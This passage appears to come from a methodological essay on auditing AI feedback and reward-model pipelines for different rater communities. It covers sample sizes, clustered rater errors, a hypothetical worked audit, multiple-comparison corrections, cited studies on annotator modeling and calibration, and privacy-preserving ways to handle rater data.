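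The shuffle test needs more data because the effect is smaller. Having an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 26.9 to 26.0 points would take about 450 raters, each with six answers to learn from and one to test on.

These calculations count people, and counting answers instead can make an audit look much stronger than it is. If m members each give k answers, the group's average has a standard error of

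√((ω² + σ²/k) / m)

where ω is how much members' true positions vary and σ is rater noise. With an ω of 17 points and a σ of 25, one answer from each of 100 people gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Ten answers from each of 10 people give 5.9, although the total is also 100. An auditor who treated those answers as independent would report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect in real ratings. They simulated two AI models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then tested whether they could distinguish the two using the ratings. They repeatedly resampled items and raters from existing datasets, either drawing new raters for every item or keeping the same raters from item to item, as happens in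 practice.

On a DICES dataset where 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 with fresh raters and 0.045 with recurring ones. On a set of toxicity ratings where the same people judged batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues note that their method needs rater codes that stay the same across items, which public datasets often omit.

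### A worked audit

Suppose a company's pipeline predicts how acceptable people find blunt correction, and 100 of its 1,000 raters belong to one community. Before looking at results, the auditor decides that a gap of 10 points would matter.

The pipeline predicts a rating of 70 for a new rater, and specifying the rater's community doesn't change the prediction. After one invented rating of 40, the prediction falls to 66, and after sixty it falls to 43. The pipeline therefore presumes that members of the community agree with everyone else, but individuals can overturn that presumption with enough ratings.

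The records contain rater codes but no repeated questions, so the auditor asks fifty raters the same question again a week later. The differences between their two answers have a standard deviation of 35 points. Dividing by √2 gives about 25 points of noise in a single answer.

The auditor then recruits 100 members of the community and 100 other people, none of whom has given feedback before, and each rates blunt correction once. The other people average 71, and the 90% interval for their gap from the prediction is from 3 points below to 5 points above. This is well within the margin, so the audit shows the default is good enough for them as a group. The community averages 58, which is 12 points below the prediction, with a 95% interval from 6 to 18 points below.

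The community's average clearly differs from the prediction, but the gap might be smaller than 10 points. The auditor therefore can't conclude either that the default is acceptable for the community or that it is wrong by an amount that matters. If the true gap is about 13 points, showing that it exceeds 10 would take more than 600 members, more than the auditor could easily recruit. The result of the audit too depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, because the company has failed if it must show that its default is acceptable, but the community has not yet succeeded if it must show that the default does harm.

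The gap may also come from the wording. To test this, the auditor asks the 100 members again, replacing "bluntly" with "directly, but without insults", and their average rises to 61. That 3-point rise is within the noise of about 3.5 points for the difference between two such averages. Most of the gap remains, so a misreading of "bluntly" is unlikely to explain all of it.

A sensible company would start new members at the community's own average and keep collecting answers. The next audit would need different members, because the answers from these 100 would now be part of the default.

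### Choosing the groups

An auditor may find or miss a problem depending on which groups they compare. Testing more groups produces more false alarms. The DICES raters' demographic traits form 96 combinations, and testing each one at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if the pipeline treated everyone equally well. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but then detecting a 10-point gap takes about 170 members of each group instead of 70. The auditor should therefore name a few groups in advance, with reasons, and treat any others as leads to follow up with new data.

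*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes two ways to check a medical model's predictions across groups. An influential method checks only a preset list of groups, while a newer test searches all the groups that appear in the data. Most methods with statistical guarantees need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. The newer test needs fewer, but most feedback datasets still have too few raters for a broad search.

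A gap between groups can also have two causes, according to *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026). One group may contain more of the cases that the model gets wrong for everybody, or the model may treat similar people from the two groups differently. For example, if members of a community mostly ask medical questions and the reward model is bad at those, its predictions for that community will be poor even if the members agree with everyone else. Comparing the model's predictions for members and for other people on the same prompts would reveal this.

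Grouping people by how they answer can reveal differences that demographic groups miss, such as attitudes to swearing. But these groups will differ on the answers used to sort them, so the auditor has to form the groups with one set of questions and test for differences with another.

### Cost and privacy

The worked audit took about 350 new answers, which is less than 1% of the nearly 42,000 judgments in MultiPref. The other tests can reuse existing data if the company has kept its rater codes. Recruitment is likely to cost more than the answers. An auditor recruiting at random would have to contact about 10,000 people to find 100 members of a community that makes up 1% of the population.

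Studies disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more raters for each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible comparisons than fewer responses on more items. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) reports, in an overview of related work, that 1,000 ratings or fewer can be enough to capture the full range of responses if more than ten people rate each item. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating twice as many documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating each document twice.

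The disagreement over how many raters an item needs is mostly about what the ratings are for. A developer who wants to rank systems by their average quality often needs only one rating per item. In Pandita and Homan's results, too, comparisons based on the majority's label often needed only one rater per item, while measures of the whole spread of answers needed dozens. An auditor wants to measure the spread, so MultiPref's four raters per item are few.

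Privacy is a reason not to collect all the data that would help an audit. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could lead developers to gather more personal data and have to store it responsibly, but they think better representation is worth the risk. Most of the audit needs less personal data. Random codes are enough for the shuffle test and repeated questions, so neither requires anyone's race, religion or politics.

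Random codes don't guarantee anonymity, because a long record of someone's opinions can reveal who they are. Chen and colleagues identified raters using a classifier trained on the raters' explanations. A company can reduce this risk by replacing the codes after each project, but then it can't follow raters from one project to the next.

Only the comparison of small groups requires data on sensitive traits, and group averages are enough for it. An independent organization could keep the list of who belongs to which group, receive the predictions and answers labeled with random codes, and return one average per group. It would have to withhold results for very small groups, because an average over three people reveals a lot about each of them. The smallest minorities would then go without an audit unless their members agreed to take part in one.
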